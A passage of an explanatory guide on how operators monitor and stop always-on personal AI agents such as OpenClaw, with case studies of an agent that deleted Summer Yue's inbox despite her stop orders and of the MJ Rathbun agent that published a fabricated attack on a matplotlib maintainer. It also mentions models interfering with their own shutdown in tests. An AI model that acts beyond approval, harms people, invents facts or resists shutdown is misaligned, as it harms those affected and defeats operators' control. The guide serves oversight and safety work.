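# Monitoring and Kill-Switch Duties for People Who Run Always-On Personal AI Agents

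## What an always-on personal agent is and how an incident unfolds

An always-on personal agent is an artificial intelligence program that keeps working while its owner sleeps, using the owner's accounts, money and name. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's answers. What makes it an agent is the addition of tools that let the model read and send email, buy things, run commands on a computer or publish text, and timers that start work without a request. The operator is the person who sets up the agent, gives it access and can switch it off. For a personal agent, this is normally one private individual, with no colleague to take over while they sleep.

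A fault in such an agent can therefore do harm for hours before anyone checks on it. How long the harm lasts and whether the first attempt to stop it works depend a good deal on how the agent's parts work together.

### One cycle of a self-hosted agent

A self-hosted agent runs on the operator's own machine or on a rented server. The best-known is OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists only a few requirements: a paid key to an AI model, a phone with WhatsApp, some comfort with typed commands, and a machine that stays on, which can be an old desktop.

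*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". It traces the loop through a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

The request arrives as a chat message at the gateway, the always-running program that links the model to chat apps, tools and timers. The gateway checks that the operator allows the sender to talk to the agent. Then it assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so for each call the gateway has to supply the recent conversation, descriptions of the available tools, and the agent's long-term memory. In OpenClaw, much of this sits in ordinary text files. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026),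 one file holds facts the agent has learned, and others describe its persona, its owner and its operating rules. OpenClaw loads these files at the start of every session, and the agent can rewrite them as it works.

A rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" is also text that the model reads. Pirch and colleagues point out that such instructions guide the model but do not enforce anything, and that later text can override them.

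The gateway now sends the context to the model, which often runs on an AI company's servers. The model's answer names a tool and the values to use with it, in this case a weather service and the owner's town. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the gateway checks the call's form before running the tool. This check catches errors such as a missing date or a malformed number, but not a correctly formed call that is unwise. An operator can add a plugin that inspects each call and blocks some of them.

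The tool then acts with the operator's credentials, the passwords and access keys that the operator has handed over. To the mail provider or the payment company, the request looks like one from the operator. The gateway adds the result to the context and calls the model again, and this time the agent writes the spreadsheet. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a maximum number of steps, so a single message can set off a long series of actions. The gateway then posts a reply in the chat and stores the record of the run, which later runs can use.

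An agent's chat reply differs from its record, which contains the tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate text. Pirch and colleagues note that how much of the record reaches the chat depends on the chat app and a verbosity setting. An operator who monitors the agent only through the chat is reading the model's own summary of what it did.

### Heartbeats, scheduled jobs and the supervisor process

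The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* describes OpenClaw as inputs, stored state and a loop. The agent does nothing without an input, though people often call it autonomous. Messages from the owner are only one kind of input, and the others keep arriving when the owner is away.

A heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals to look for work. Until the summer of 2026, OpenClaw's default was every 30 minutes around the clock, or every hour with some kinds of login to Anthropic's models, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. A 30-minute interval meant 16 rounds in an eight-hour night. On each round, the gateway sent the model a standing instruction to read a checklist file, follow it, and answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. By default, the results were not sent to any chat. The agent could still use its tools during these rounds, so an operator who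 hadn't changed the settings might wake up with no message about what it had done overnight.

A scheduled job, or cron job, is a task set to run at a given time or interval. OpenClaw runs its schedule inside the gateway process, outside the model, and keeps the jobs in a database. No jobs start while the gateway is stopped, but the schedule is still there when it restarts. Other people's actions can also start a run. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes triggers for incoming email and for webhooks, which are web addresses that other programs can call.

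In August 2026, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* combined heartbeats and scheduled jobs under the name Automations. The gateway no longer reads the old checklist file, so operators who relied on it have to run a repair command to carry its contents over. Work that the agent missed during a restart can now run afterwards, which is convenient after an ordinary restart but may be unwanted after an emergency stop. The release also adds two safeguards: a recurring job disables itself after ten failed runs in a row, and operators who have set up a destination for alerts get one by default after two. Both safeguards count only failures of execution, so an agent that successfully sends the wrong email triggers neither.

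Counters can also overstate an agent's activity. Hermes, another self-hosted agent, counts the heartbeats it has fired, but Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* warns that this count does not prove that the model answered or that any message went out.

The supervisor process runs underneath all this. It is system software that restarts a program when it exits, so that an agent that crashes doesn't stay down until its owner notices. But ending the gateway's process by force may achieve nothing, because the supervisor will treat the exit as a crash and start the gateway again.

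An orderly stop may not be permanent, according to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*. On Linux, the gateway's stop command keeps the supervisor from restarting the gateway, but it can still come back at the next login or boot. On a Mac, the plain stop command lasts only for the current session, and an operator has to add `--disable` for the stop to survive a reboot.

An operator who does not know how the Mac app is set up cannot tell whether quitting it will stop the gateway. In a fresh installation, quitting the app also stops the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS* explains that this changes once the operator turns on the setting that keeps OpenClaw running in the background, because the gateway then stays on after the app quits. If the gateway crashes while the app is running it, the app restarts it after 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, and gives up only after a fifth rapid failure.

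### Self-hosted and hosted agents

A hosted agent runs on a company's servers. OpenAI launched its hosted agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes them as rivals to Meta's Muse. A Dot has its own virtual computer and can use more than 10,000 plugins for services such as Gmail, Slack and Instacart, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal.

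Seen from the outside, the two kinds do much the same work. They differ in who can see it and who can end it.

A self-hosted agent's full record is stored on the operator's disk, where the operator can read all of it and nobody else has a reason to. The company that supplies the model receives the text of each call and can block the operator's key, but it cannot easily tell whether the agent is doing what the operator asked or making a mistake. The companies behind the email or payment accounts see requests made with a valid login. Any of these companies might cut the agent off if its traffic looks abusive, but only the operator can both recognise the harm and shut down the whole agent, so nobody can do both while the operator is asleep, on a plane or in hospital.

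With a hosted agent, the company owns the machine. It can keep its own logs, look for the same fault across many users, and halt one agent or all of them even while users are asleep. Users get only the views and controls the company builds. OpenAI is adding an activity view to Dots, where Сизов reports that users can follow current tasks and stop any of them. Some actions also require the user's approval. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Wallet, a feature for completing purchases within ChatGPT with the user's approval. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent starts a refund request only after the user has approved it. An approval step lets a person stop an action before it happens, which a later alarm cannot do. However, it covers only the actions the company has chosen to include, and it loses most of its benefit if the user taps "approve"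 by habit.

Users of hosted agents still have some responsibility. A hosted agent with access to a person's email can embarrass that person as much as a self-hosted one can. The user decides which accounts to connect and is most likely to know that a message should not have been sent.

Both kinds are in wide use. Wang and colleagues report more than 220,000 deployed instances of OpenClaw in early 2026. By May 2026, its page on the code-sharing site GitHub had over 360,000 stars, the sixth-highest total there, according to Pirch and colleagues. The numbers are larger for hosted agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). OpenAI first offered Dots only to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, which starts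 at $100 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. Since December 2, 2026, OpenAI has offered Dots worldwide on its Pro, Business and cheaper Plus plans, and has switched them on by default for Enterprise customers.

None of these figures measures how many agents are in use on a given day. A star is only a bookmark, an instance may sit idle, and some people never return to the accounts they open. The OpenClaw count is also months older than the Muse one. Still, hosted agents very probably outnumber self-hosted ones by a wide margin, and the smaller group of people who host their own agents must do all the monitoring themselves.

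### The timeline of an incident

Suppose an agent with access to its owner's contacts misreads an instruction and begins sending four unwanted messages a minute. The onset is at 1:00 a.m., when the first message goes out. Detection comes at 4:00, when the owner gets up, sees a puzzled reply on the phone and understands what is happening. The decision to stop the agent comes at 4:04, after four minutes of reading and doubt. The stop comes at 4:10, when the last message goes out. Repair follows, through apologies, corrections and a change to the agent's settings. The owner also gives notice to those affected, who may need to know that the messages were not genuine, or that the agent passed on something private about them.

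The intervals between the first four moments have names. Time to detect runs from the onset until someone able to act knows of the harm. The last words of that definition matter, because the first recipient knew at one o'clock that something was odd but had no way to stop the agent, and perhaps no way to reach its operator. Time to decide runs from that knowledge to the choice to stop. Time to stop runs from the choice until the harmful activity ends. If the harm accumulates at a steady rate, its size follows:

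harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

In the example, this gives 4 × (180 + 4 + 6) = 760 messages. Operators can also use the formula to compare possible improvements. An alert that cut detection time from three hours to an hour and a half would prevent 360 messages. Halving the last ten minutes, with a faster decision and a better stop button, would prevent 20. Each minute saved prevents four messages at any stage, so detection matters more here only because it takes much longer.

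But when the agent acts quickly and the operator is attentive, effort is better spent on the stop button. Suppose the agent sends 400 messages a minute, the owner notices after one minute, and deciding and stopping again take ten. The agent sends 4,400 messages in that time. Halving the detection time would prevent 200 of them, while halving the last ten minutes would prevent 2,000.

The formula also includes the rate, which people easily overlook. In the first example, a limit of two messages a minute would have prevented 380 messages, slightly more than the improved alert, even while the owner slept. A cap on the total, such as 50 messages a day, would have prevented even more of the 760 messages sent overnight, whether or not anyone was watching.

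The formula fails when harm does not accumulate steadily. An agent that deletes 50 emails a minute empties an inbox of 500 in ten minutes, so it makes no difference whether the owner notices after 90 minutes or three hours. Some harms consist of a single act, such as a large payment or the publication of a password, and can only be prevented beforehand, through an approval step, a spending limit, or withholding access from the agent. The formula also does not cover what happens after the agent is stopped. People can keep reading a false statement for as long as it stays online, so the timeline also includes repair and notice.

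### Four levels of stopping

"Stopping the agent" can mean several things, and an operator who has done one may believe they have done them all. The table lists four levels of stopping, each of which leaves something untouched that only a further level can reach.

| Level | What the operator does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the task | Cancels the current run | Timers and incoming messages start new runs |
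| Stop the gateway | Shuts it down through the supervisor process and disables its scheduled jobs | The gateway may return after a reboot; keys and logins still work |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's keys and logins at each service | Messages, posts and payments already made remain |
| Withdraw the output | Deletes posts, cancels orders, asks for money back | Copies, and whatever recipients have already done |

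The quickest way to stop an agent is to abort its current task, which a stop command typed into OpenClaw's chat is meant to do. This suits an agent that has misunderstood one request. If a scheduled job or a mistaken line in a memory file caused the problem, it can return at the next heartbeat, within half an hour.

Stopping the gateway also stops the timers, but the jobs stay in the database, so the operator has to disable the faulty one before the gateway runs again. The gateway may not stop immediately. When someone requests the stop through OpenClaw's own chat, OpenClaw lets current work finish and cancels whatever remains after a grace period. The message the operator sees confirms only that a stop is pending.

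Revoking credentials works from any device, even one far from the machine, and remains effective if the gateway comes back online or a stranger has copied the keys. It takes time, because an agent with access to eight services has eight sets of keys to cancel. Cancelling only the model key is faster and prevents the agent from choosing further actions, but it may not stop every scheduled job, because OpenClaw can also schedule plain commands and scripts, some of which run without the model.

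Withdrawal is the last step and the least certain. An operator can delete a blog post in seconds but cannot remove an email from someone else's inbox, and a refund depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the money.

The kill path is the chain of steps that carries out the operator's decision to stop the agent. A kill switch is a single control that starts this chain. The switch can work while the path fails, for example when the switch aborts a task but a timer is causing the harm.

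### Three senses of duty

An operator's duty to monitor an agent, or to keep a working kill switch, can be of three kinds. It may be a legal obligation that comes from a statute, a contract or negligence law, and that a court or public authority can enforce. It may be a community rule, which binds people who want to take part in something, and those who break it are usually excluded. For example, a website may require the operators of automated accounts to answer complaints. Or it may be good practice, which nobody enforces and which is based on experience, like the alerting habits of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running.

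The same act can fall under one or more of these headings. For most hobbyists, reading the agent's record every morning is only good practice. If the agent edits a shared encyclopedia, the community there may demand that its operator monitor it, and if the agent handles other people's personal data, the law may also impose requirements. An operator who neglects the morning check may therefore lose nothing, lose an account, or owe somebody compensation, depending on what the agent was doing and whom it affected.

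## The deleted inbox of February 2026: stop messages that did not work

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email from Summer Yue's inbox and kept going while she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She was watching the agent and soon saw that something was wrong, but the kill path between her phone and the program failed, so the harm came mainly from the time it took to stop the agent.

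### From a test inbox to a real one

Yue had first tried the agent on what she called her "toy" inbox. It worked well there for weeks and earned her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that it was archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

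Yue posted screenshots on X of what followed, and Willison (2026) reproduces one of them. The agent searched the inbox and then ran commands with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", sparing only messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and ended the agent's processes.

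The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry with AI-generated text in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Some may have been recoverable, because the comments in the screenshot refer to trashing mail and the commands suggest the account was on Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

Afterwards, Yue told the agent that she could not get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's reply, in which it admitted the violation, apologised and promised not to repeat it. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote her request into its long-term memory file as a permanent rule.

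The screenshot shows that Yue sent her first order about a minute after her first question and was still typing orders some two minutes later. She then had to run to the machine. Nobody has published the time of the first deletion, but Yue was reading the commands as they appeared, so a better alert would probably have saved few emails. A stop that worked at 6:01 would have saved everything the agent deleted after that.

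### How compaction can remove an instruction

Yue blamed compaction for the lost instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email the agent fetches takes up part of it. When the window is nearly full, the agent software compacts the older text by replacing it with a shorter summary, which the model uses from then on. Tom's Hardware compares this to a JPEG image, which saves space by discarding detail, though it is harder to predict which details a summary will lose.

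As the agent reads hundreds of emails, an instruction given at the start of the job moves closer to being summarized along with other older text. The summary may keep the task (clear out this inbox) but drop the condition (ask first). The text the model reads then no longer contains the condition, so the agent has a task with no restriction on how to do it.

By Yue's account, her toy inbox was too small to make the agent summarise its older context. The weeks of good results therefore showed only that the agent followed her instruction while it could still read it. An operator can test what happens after a summary by using OpenClaw's chat command `/compact`, which summarises older context on demand. The operator gives the agent a harmless restriction, sends the command, and checks whether the agent still observes the restriction. A failure is informative, but a success does not guarantee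 that the next summary will preserve the restriction.

Compaction fits the facts, but it is Yue's own explanation. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs, full transcript or postmortem from OpenClaw's developers are public. It also reports that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, which could also have contributed to the deletions. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) mentions that the agent may have reverted to its behaviour from the toy inbox. The uncertainty matters less to an operator than it might seem, because in each account the only safeguard against deletion was an instruction in a chat.

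This also limits the remedies that people proposed to Yue. A rule in the memory file survives compaction, but it is still text that the model may misapply. A larger context window only postpones compaction. Some commenters suggested a second OpenClaw to watch the first, but it would have its own context window and could lose its instructions in the same way. A mail login that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented the deletions even if the model forgot its instructions.

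### Why the stop messages did not match

OpenClaw already had a stop command that bypassed the model. The gateway checked each chat message for the command before treating the message as conversation. The code is in a mirrored copy of *Agents: add subagent orchestration controls*, a commit from before the fix.

The gateway first removed any spaces around the message and put it in lower case. It then checked whether the result exactly matched `/stop` or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. If it did, and the sender had permission to give commands, the gateway aborted the run in that conversation and emptied its queue of waiting messages. It also stopped any sub-agents (helpers that the main agent had started) and any helpers they had started. Any other message counted as ordinary conversation.

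None of Yue's messages passed this check. "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" both failed because they contain words besides "stop". "Stop!" would also have failed, because the code did not remove punctuation. Readers told Yue afterwards that "stop" alone would have matched. It would probably have ended the deletions too, but that is an inference, since the version and settings she was using are not public.

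Yue's messages may never have reached the model while it was deleting her emails. openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, keeps an older copy of the message queue documentation. In that copy, the default mode is "collect", which holds messages that arrive during a run and delivers them to the model together when the run ends. If Yue's installation used this default, her orders to stop were held until the run she wanted to end was over. The code and the queue make this simpler explanation more likely than the one in Slashdot's summary, where "ignoring" her commands suggests that the agent read them and carried on.

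OpenClaw's developers responded quickly with *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, which added 14 phrases to the list, including Yue's messages from 6:02 and 6:03. The fix also made the gateway ignore punctuation at the end of a message and treat curly and straight apostrophes alike, which matters because many phones insert curly ones. Its tests still required that "do not do that" not stop the agent. Soon after, the release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1 included that phrase among the stop messages, along with stop words in nine languages besides English (OpenClaw, 2026).

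By autumn, the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* had gained "halt" and no longer included "wait".

| Message | Before the fix | After the first fix | In the autumn 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | Stops the run | Stops the run | Listed |
| wait | Stops the run | Stops the run | Not listed |
| STOP OPENCLAW | No effect | Stops the run | Listed |
| Stop don't do anything | No effect | Stops the run | Listed |
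| Do not do that | No effect | No effect | Listed |
| Stop deleting my emails | No effect | No effect | Not listed |

The strict matching was deliberate. An older test even required that "stop please" should not count, and according to the February release notes, a stop phrase must still stand alone in the new version. This rule is sensible because people also use the word in ordinary requests, such as "find the nearest bus stop" or "stop my gym membership". But an unwanted abort usually means repeating a request, or at worst tidying up a half-finished job, while a missed stop can result in a deleted inbox. People in a hurry also tend to name the thing they want to end, and no list of stop phrases can contain every such sentence.

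An operator can avoid the problem by choosing one stop command, preferably `/stop`, and practising it on a harmless task, then repeating the practice after each update. It also helps to decide in advance who else may use the command. Under the February code, a partner at home who saw the deletions could have stopped them from another phone only if Yue had given that person permission.

### What a chat stop leaves running

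OpenClaw has since changed how it handles messages that are not stop commands. By default, the gateway now passes a new message to the model during the run, in a mode called "steer". A correction such as "keep anything from my bank" can therefore take effect before the job is over, which is an improvement on a queue that holds everything until the end.

However, steering does not interrupt a tool call that is already running, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. If the model has requested several calls in sequence, the gateway lets the running call finish and skips the rest. If it has requested them in parallel, they all run. The model receives the message only after that, and then chooses what to do next. The comment about looping in Yue's screenshot suggests that the agent had put a loop inside a single command. In that case, the model would have received a steered message only after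 the loop had finished with the old mail.

According to the same documentation, asking the agent in ordinary language to stop does not confirm that the work has stopped. A stop command takes a separate route through the gateway and reports the actual outcome, so an operator who gets no such report should assume the agent is still running.

Operators who might forget a stop phrase can set the queue to "interrupt", so that every new message aborts the current run and starts a fresh one. The drawbacks are that a passing remark will break off a long job and that the fresh run puts the model back in control. For an agent that can delete or send things, interrupting still seems a better default than steering, because an operator under stress can end the current run with any sentence.

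Even a correctly typed `/stop` does not stop everything. It acts only on the conversation in which the operator sends it, so a scheduled job in a separate session may keep running. So may background processes, which are commands the agent has started and left to run on their own. OpenClaw's instructions for ending one are to ask the agent to run a kill command with the process's identifier. A deletion script running in the background would therefore continue until the agent had understood the request and identified the right process. An operator with access to the computer can end the process directly, as Yue did.

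An emergency stop that depends on the agent's cooperation is unreliable. The model may have lost the relevant instruction or be following orders that a stranger hid in an email. The model's provider may have an outage. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. A stop carried out by the gateway, the operating system or the mail provider works the same way regardless of the model's output.

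Those controls can also fail when the chat app is down or the gateway freezes, because a chat command depends on both. Site reliability engineers know this problem from shutdown controls that fail with the system they are meant to stop. The operator of a personal agent therefore needs at least one way to stop the agent or cut off its access without going through the gateway, such as logging in to the machine remotely or revoking access on the mail provider's page.

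### Stopping the gateway, and what can undo it

To shut down the gateway itself, the operator types `openclaw gateway stop` into a terminal. An operator who is away from the machine needs to have set up remote access beforehand. Even then, the command can fail without the operator noticing. OpenClaw requires the `--force` option when the command comes from a script, so a phone shortcut that runs the plain command may do nothing. On a Mac, according to OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision*, the program rejects the stop command if it comes from the agent's own shell, and the agent gets only a message with instructions to run it from outside.

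The gateway can give current work up to 5 seconds to finish under the Mac's supervisor process, but up to 315 seconds under systemd, the usual supervisor on Linux. An agent deleting 50 emails a minute could remove about 260 more in 315 seconds. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, however, describes the gateway as aborting running work promptly. An operator who sends `/stop` before shutting down the gateway does not need to know which description is right.

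This order also helps when the gateway restarts. As it shuts down, the gateway records which conversations had work in progress, and at the next start it prompts the agent to inspect the current state and continue. According to an earlier version of the same guide, this happens after crashes as well as restarts, without any configuration by operators. The feature is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency stop it could cause the agent to resume the harmful work.

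An ordinary stop leads to such a recovery according to OpenClaw's recovery guide, but not according to its page on managing the gateway. Killing the gateway's process by force is more dangerous, because the supervisor process may restart the gateway, which could then prompt the agent to continue clearing the inbox. If the operator aborts the task first, there should be no interrupted work to resume.

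At least one operator seems to have had a version of this problem. *When your agent becomes the thing you need to debug* (claudenews, 2026) comments on a post by someone who was repairing a self-hosted OpenClaw agent. Each time the gateway came back, the agent resumed its interrupted work, which killed the gateway again. The account is second-hand, but this kind of loop can easily occur when an agent recovers automatically and can run commands on its own host.

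On Linux, an operator who wants the gateway to stay down can mask the service. A masked service can't be started, even by a direct command, and OpenClaw does not remove the mask, so the operator has to unmask it by hand. Editing the restart settings in the service file is less reliable. *Upgrade Hygiene* (2026), a guide by an operator who followed OpenClaw's releases from January to May, reports that updates rewrote this file and dropped custom settings without warning. A stop that depends on those settings may therefore fail after an update.

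### Stop controls in other agents

Other agents divide up their stop controls in similar ways. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Ctrl+C cancels the current answer. To stop background sub-agents, the user presses Ctrl+X and Ctrl+K, then repeats this within three seconds to confirm. As in OpenClaw, ending the visible task and ending the work behind it are separate actions, but Claude Code's user can end the background sub-agents from the keyboard without asking the model to do it.

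Closing an agent's app may only postpone the agent's work. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, gained scheduled tasks in February 2026. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes, tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. If a task fell due while the app was closed, Cowork skipped it, then ran it automatically once the user reopened the app. Someone who closed the app to stop a faulty task could therefore set it off by reopening the app to delete it.

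Users of hosted agents such as Dots and Muse have no Mac mini of their own on which to stop the agent. They depend on the stop controls that the company provides, such as the activity view in Dots. Their only independent option is to revoke the agent's access on the mail provider's website. It helps to find that page before an emergency, since it may be several menus deep.

### Harm that outruns any human stop

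All these controls work only if there is time to use them. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechRadar story, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. Yue sent her four messages over about three minutes, so a deletion that fast would have finished well before the last one.

Even ideal conditions would not have helped much. Suppose the user is looking at the screen and takes ten seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and press the right keys. The agent has deleted 4,800 files by then. If the user is in another room and takes a minute to stop it, the agent deletes 28,800. A stop button is still worth having, because it saves the remaining files and many harms happen more slowly. But it cannot be the main protection against a program that can do its damage before a person can find their phone.

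At this speed, safeguards have to be in place before the agent starts. A limit that halts the agent after 20 deletions and waits for approval would cap the loss at 20 files. The limit has to count deletions rather than tool calls, since one command can delete thousands of files and still count as a single call. One way to do this is to give the agent a tool that deletes one file at a time and keeps its own count. The agent must have no other way to delete files, or it can bypass the tool.

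Permissions are simpler and do not depend on counting. An agent with read-only access to a folder cannot delete its files, and one that has to change files can work on a copy. Restrictions can make an agent less useful. Krebs on Security (2026) observes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, and for many people that is the whole attraction. But few tasks need every permission at once. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make without being able to delete email.

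Backups protect the data that the agent does need to change. They have to be out of its reach, because an agent with the operator's login may be able to delete the backup along with the original. A folder that syncs across devices is not a backup on its own, since the service may copy deletions to every device within seconds. An external drive is slow, but if the operator unplugs it after each backup, the agent cannot erase it between backups.

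## The MJ Rathbun agent: left running for six days after it attacked a volunteer

Summer Yue decided within minutes to stop her agent but struggled to do it. In the same month, February 2026, another OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Its operator heard about the trouble from the agent itself and could have shut it off at any time, but left it running for six more days.

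### From a rejected code change to a public attack

The volunteer was Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Most information about the case comes from The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which Shambaugh followed with three more posts.

Matplotlib's maintainers had been receiving many poor contributions from AI coding tools, so they required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code. MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement anyway. According to Willison, it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib uses such tasks to train beginners, and Shambaugh wrote in his second post that he had spent longer describing this one than he would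 have spent making the change himself. He closed the pull request. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and the wider web for material. In the post, it accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice and fear that a machine would replace him, and it presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it drew lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back".

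A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to reconstruct the agent's activity from public GitHub data. According to Shambaugh's third post, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours into that period. The dates below follow from that record and from the timing of the posts.

| Date in February 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10, evening | The 59-hour block begins; the agent submits its code and Shambaugh closes the request |
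| Wednesday 11, early | The agent publishes the attack |
| Thursday 12 | Shambaugh publishes his first account |
| Friday 13 | The block ends; the agent has apologised but the attack is still online, and nobody has claimed the agent |
| About Tuesday 17 | The operator makes an anonymous statement |
| Soon afterwards | The account goes quiet |

Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full GitHub discussion. The technology news site Ars Technica then ran an article containing fabricated quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Shambaugh guesses that the tool could not open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and invented something plausible instead.

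### How the operator supervised the agent

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's fourth post, which quotes the statement at length. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts rather than the operator's.

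That isolation protected the operator from the agent but left other people to protect themselves. "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account," the operator reasoned, as quoted in a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) Shambaugh closed the PR, and the agent attacked him for it.

The agent managed its own schedule. The operator had told it to create and manage scheduled jobs for almost everything, including finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. An operator who delegates scheduling may not know which jobs exist, and so which ones to disable in an emergency.

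The operator wanted to read the agent's blog instead of receiving messages, so they also told it to blog often. But the blog was public, so the operator couldn't read the attack there before everyone else could. Each post was also only the model's own summary, like a chat reply.

The agent still sent the operator some messages. When it mentioned a comment on one of its code changes, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". These replies removed the closest thing the setup had to an approval step, which was the agent telling a person when outsiders contacted it.

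No company was in a position to monitor or stop the agent in the operator's place. The operator switched between models from several providers, so each provider saw only part of the agent's activity. Any of them could have refused further calls, but the operator could have kept using the others.

### Six days without a decision

The agent posted a link to its attack on the matplotlib page, and people objected. It then messaged the operator about the negative feedback. The operator said they replied only "you should act more professional". The operator denied reviewing the attack before it was published and did not say when they first read it.

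A later comment from the agent's account partly supports this. According to the comment, the agent was told only after the matplotlib dispute to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens on arguments. The comment also describes the agent as having deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight.

Nobody has published the times of these messages. If the first one reached the operator only at the end of the 59-hour block, 51 hours after the attack, the agent would still have run for 93 of the 144 hours in those six days after its operator knew of the complaints. If the message arrived within an hour of the attack, the agent ran for at least 143 hours after the operator knew.

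Once the operator had decided to stop the agent, doing so would have taken very little of that time. The blog posts, comments and code changes all went through GitHub's command-line tool, so cancelling the one key that gave the agent access to GitHub would probably have ended all three. That is one answer to the question, in the comment from the agent's account, of what an operator can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note".

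Most of the delay was therefore probably time to decide, which more alerts alone would not have shortened. The operator had already received and answered messages about negative feedback. A better-worded alert might have helped a little. "Negative feedback" sounds like a problem with manners, and the operator replied with five words of advice about manners. An alert reading "I have published an article accusing a named person of prejudice" would have been harder to answer so briefly.

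The operator gave no reason for the delay. Shambaugh suspects that once the story spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. An operator can switch off an agent without revealing who they are, so a wish to stay anonymous doesn't explain the delay. It probably also mattered who was being harmed. Yue ran to her computer when she was losing her own email, but MJ Rathbun's operator was losing nothing. Shambaugh wrote, in what is evidently his own Hacker News comment, that the situation had "completely upended" his life.

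An operator can make part of the decision in advance by listing a few events that call for stopping the agent before any discussion, such as a complaint the operator cannot immediately explain or the agent publishing criticism of a named private person. When a message arrives, the operator then only has to check whether it describes something on the list. Stopping an agent like this one on weak evidence makes sense because a day's pause leaves a few bugs unfixed, while another day of running may do a stranger much more harm than that.

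Under a stricter arrangement, the agent's access expires every day unless the operator reads the record and then renews it. If the operator is undecided, the agent stops by default. However, renewal can become a habit, like any other approval, and the rule doesn't restrain an operator who wants to see what the agent will do next.

The operator also never decided what to do about the post. The agent did not attack anyone else during the six days, so the continuing harm to Shambaugh came mainly from the post staying online. Stopping the agent would not have removed it, so taking it down on the first day would have helped him more. But deleting a post removes evidence, and Shambaugh later asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. An operator can limit the harm and keep the evidence by saving the post and the agent's logs, then replacing the public page with a correction.

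### Instruction files that changed without a record

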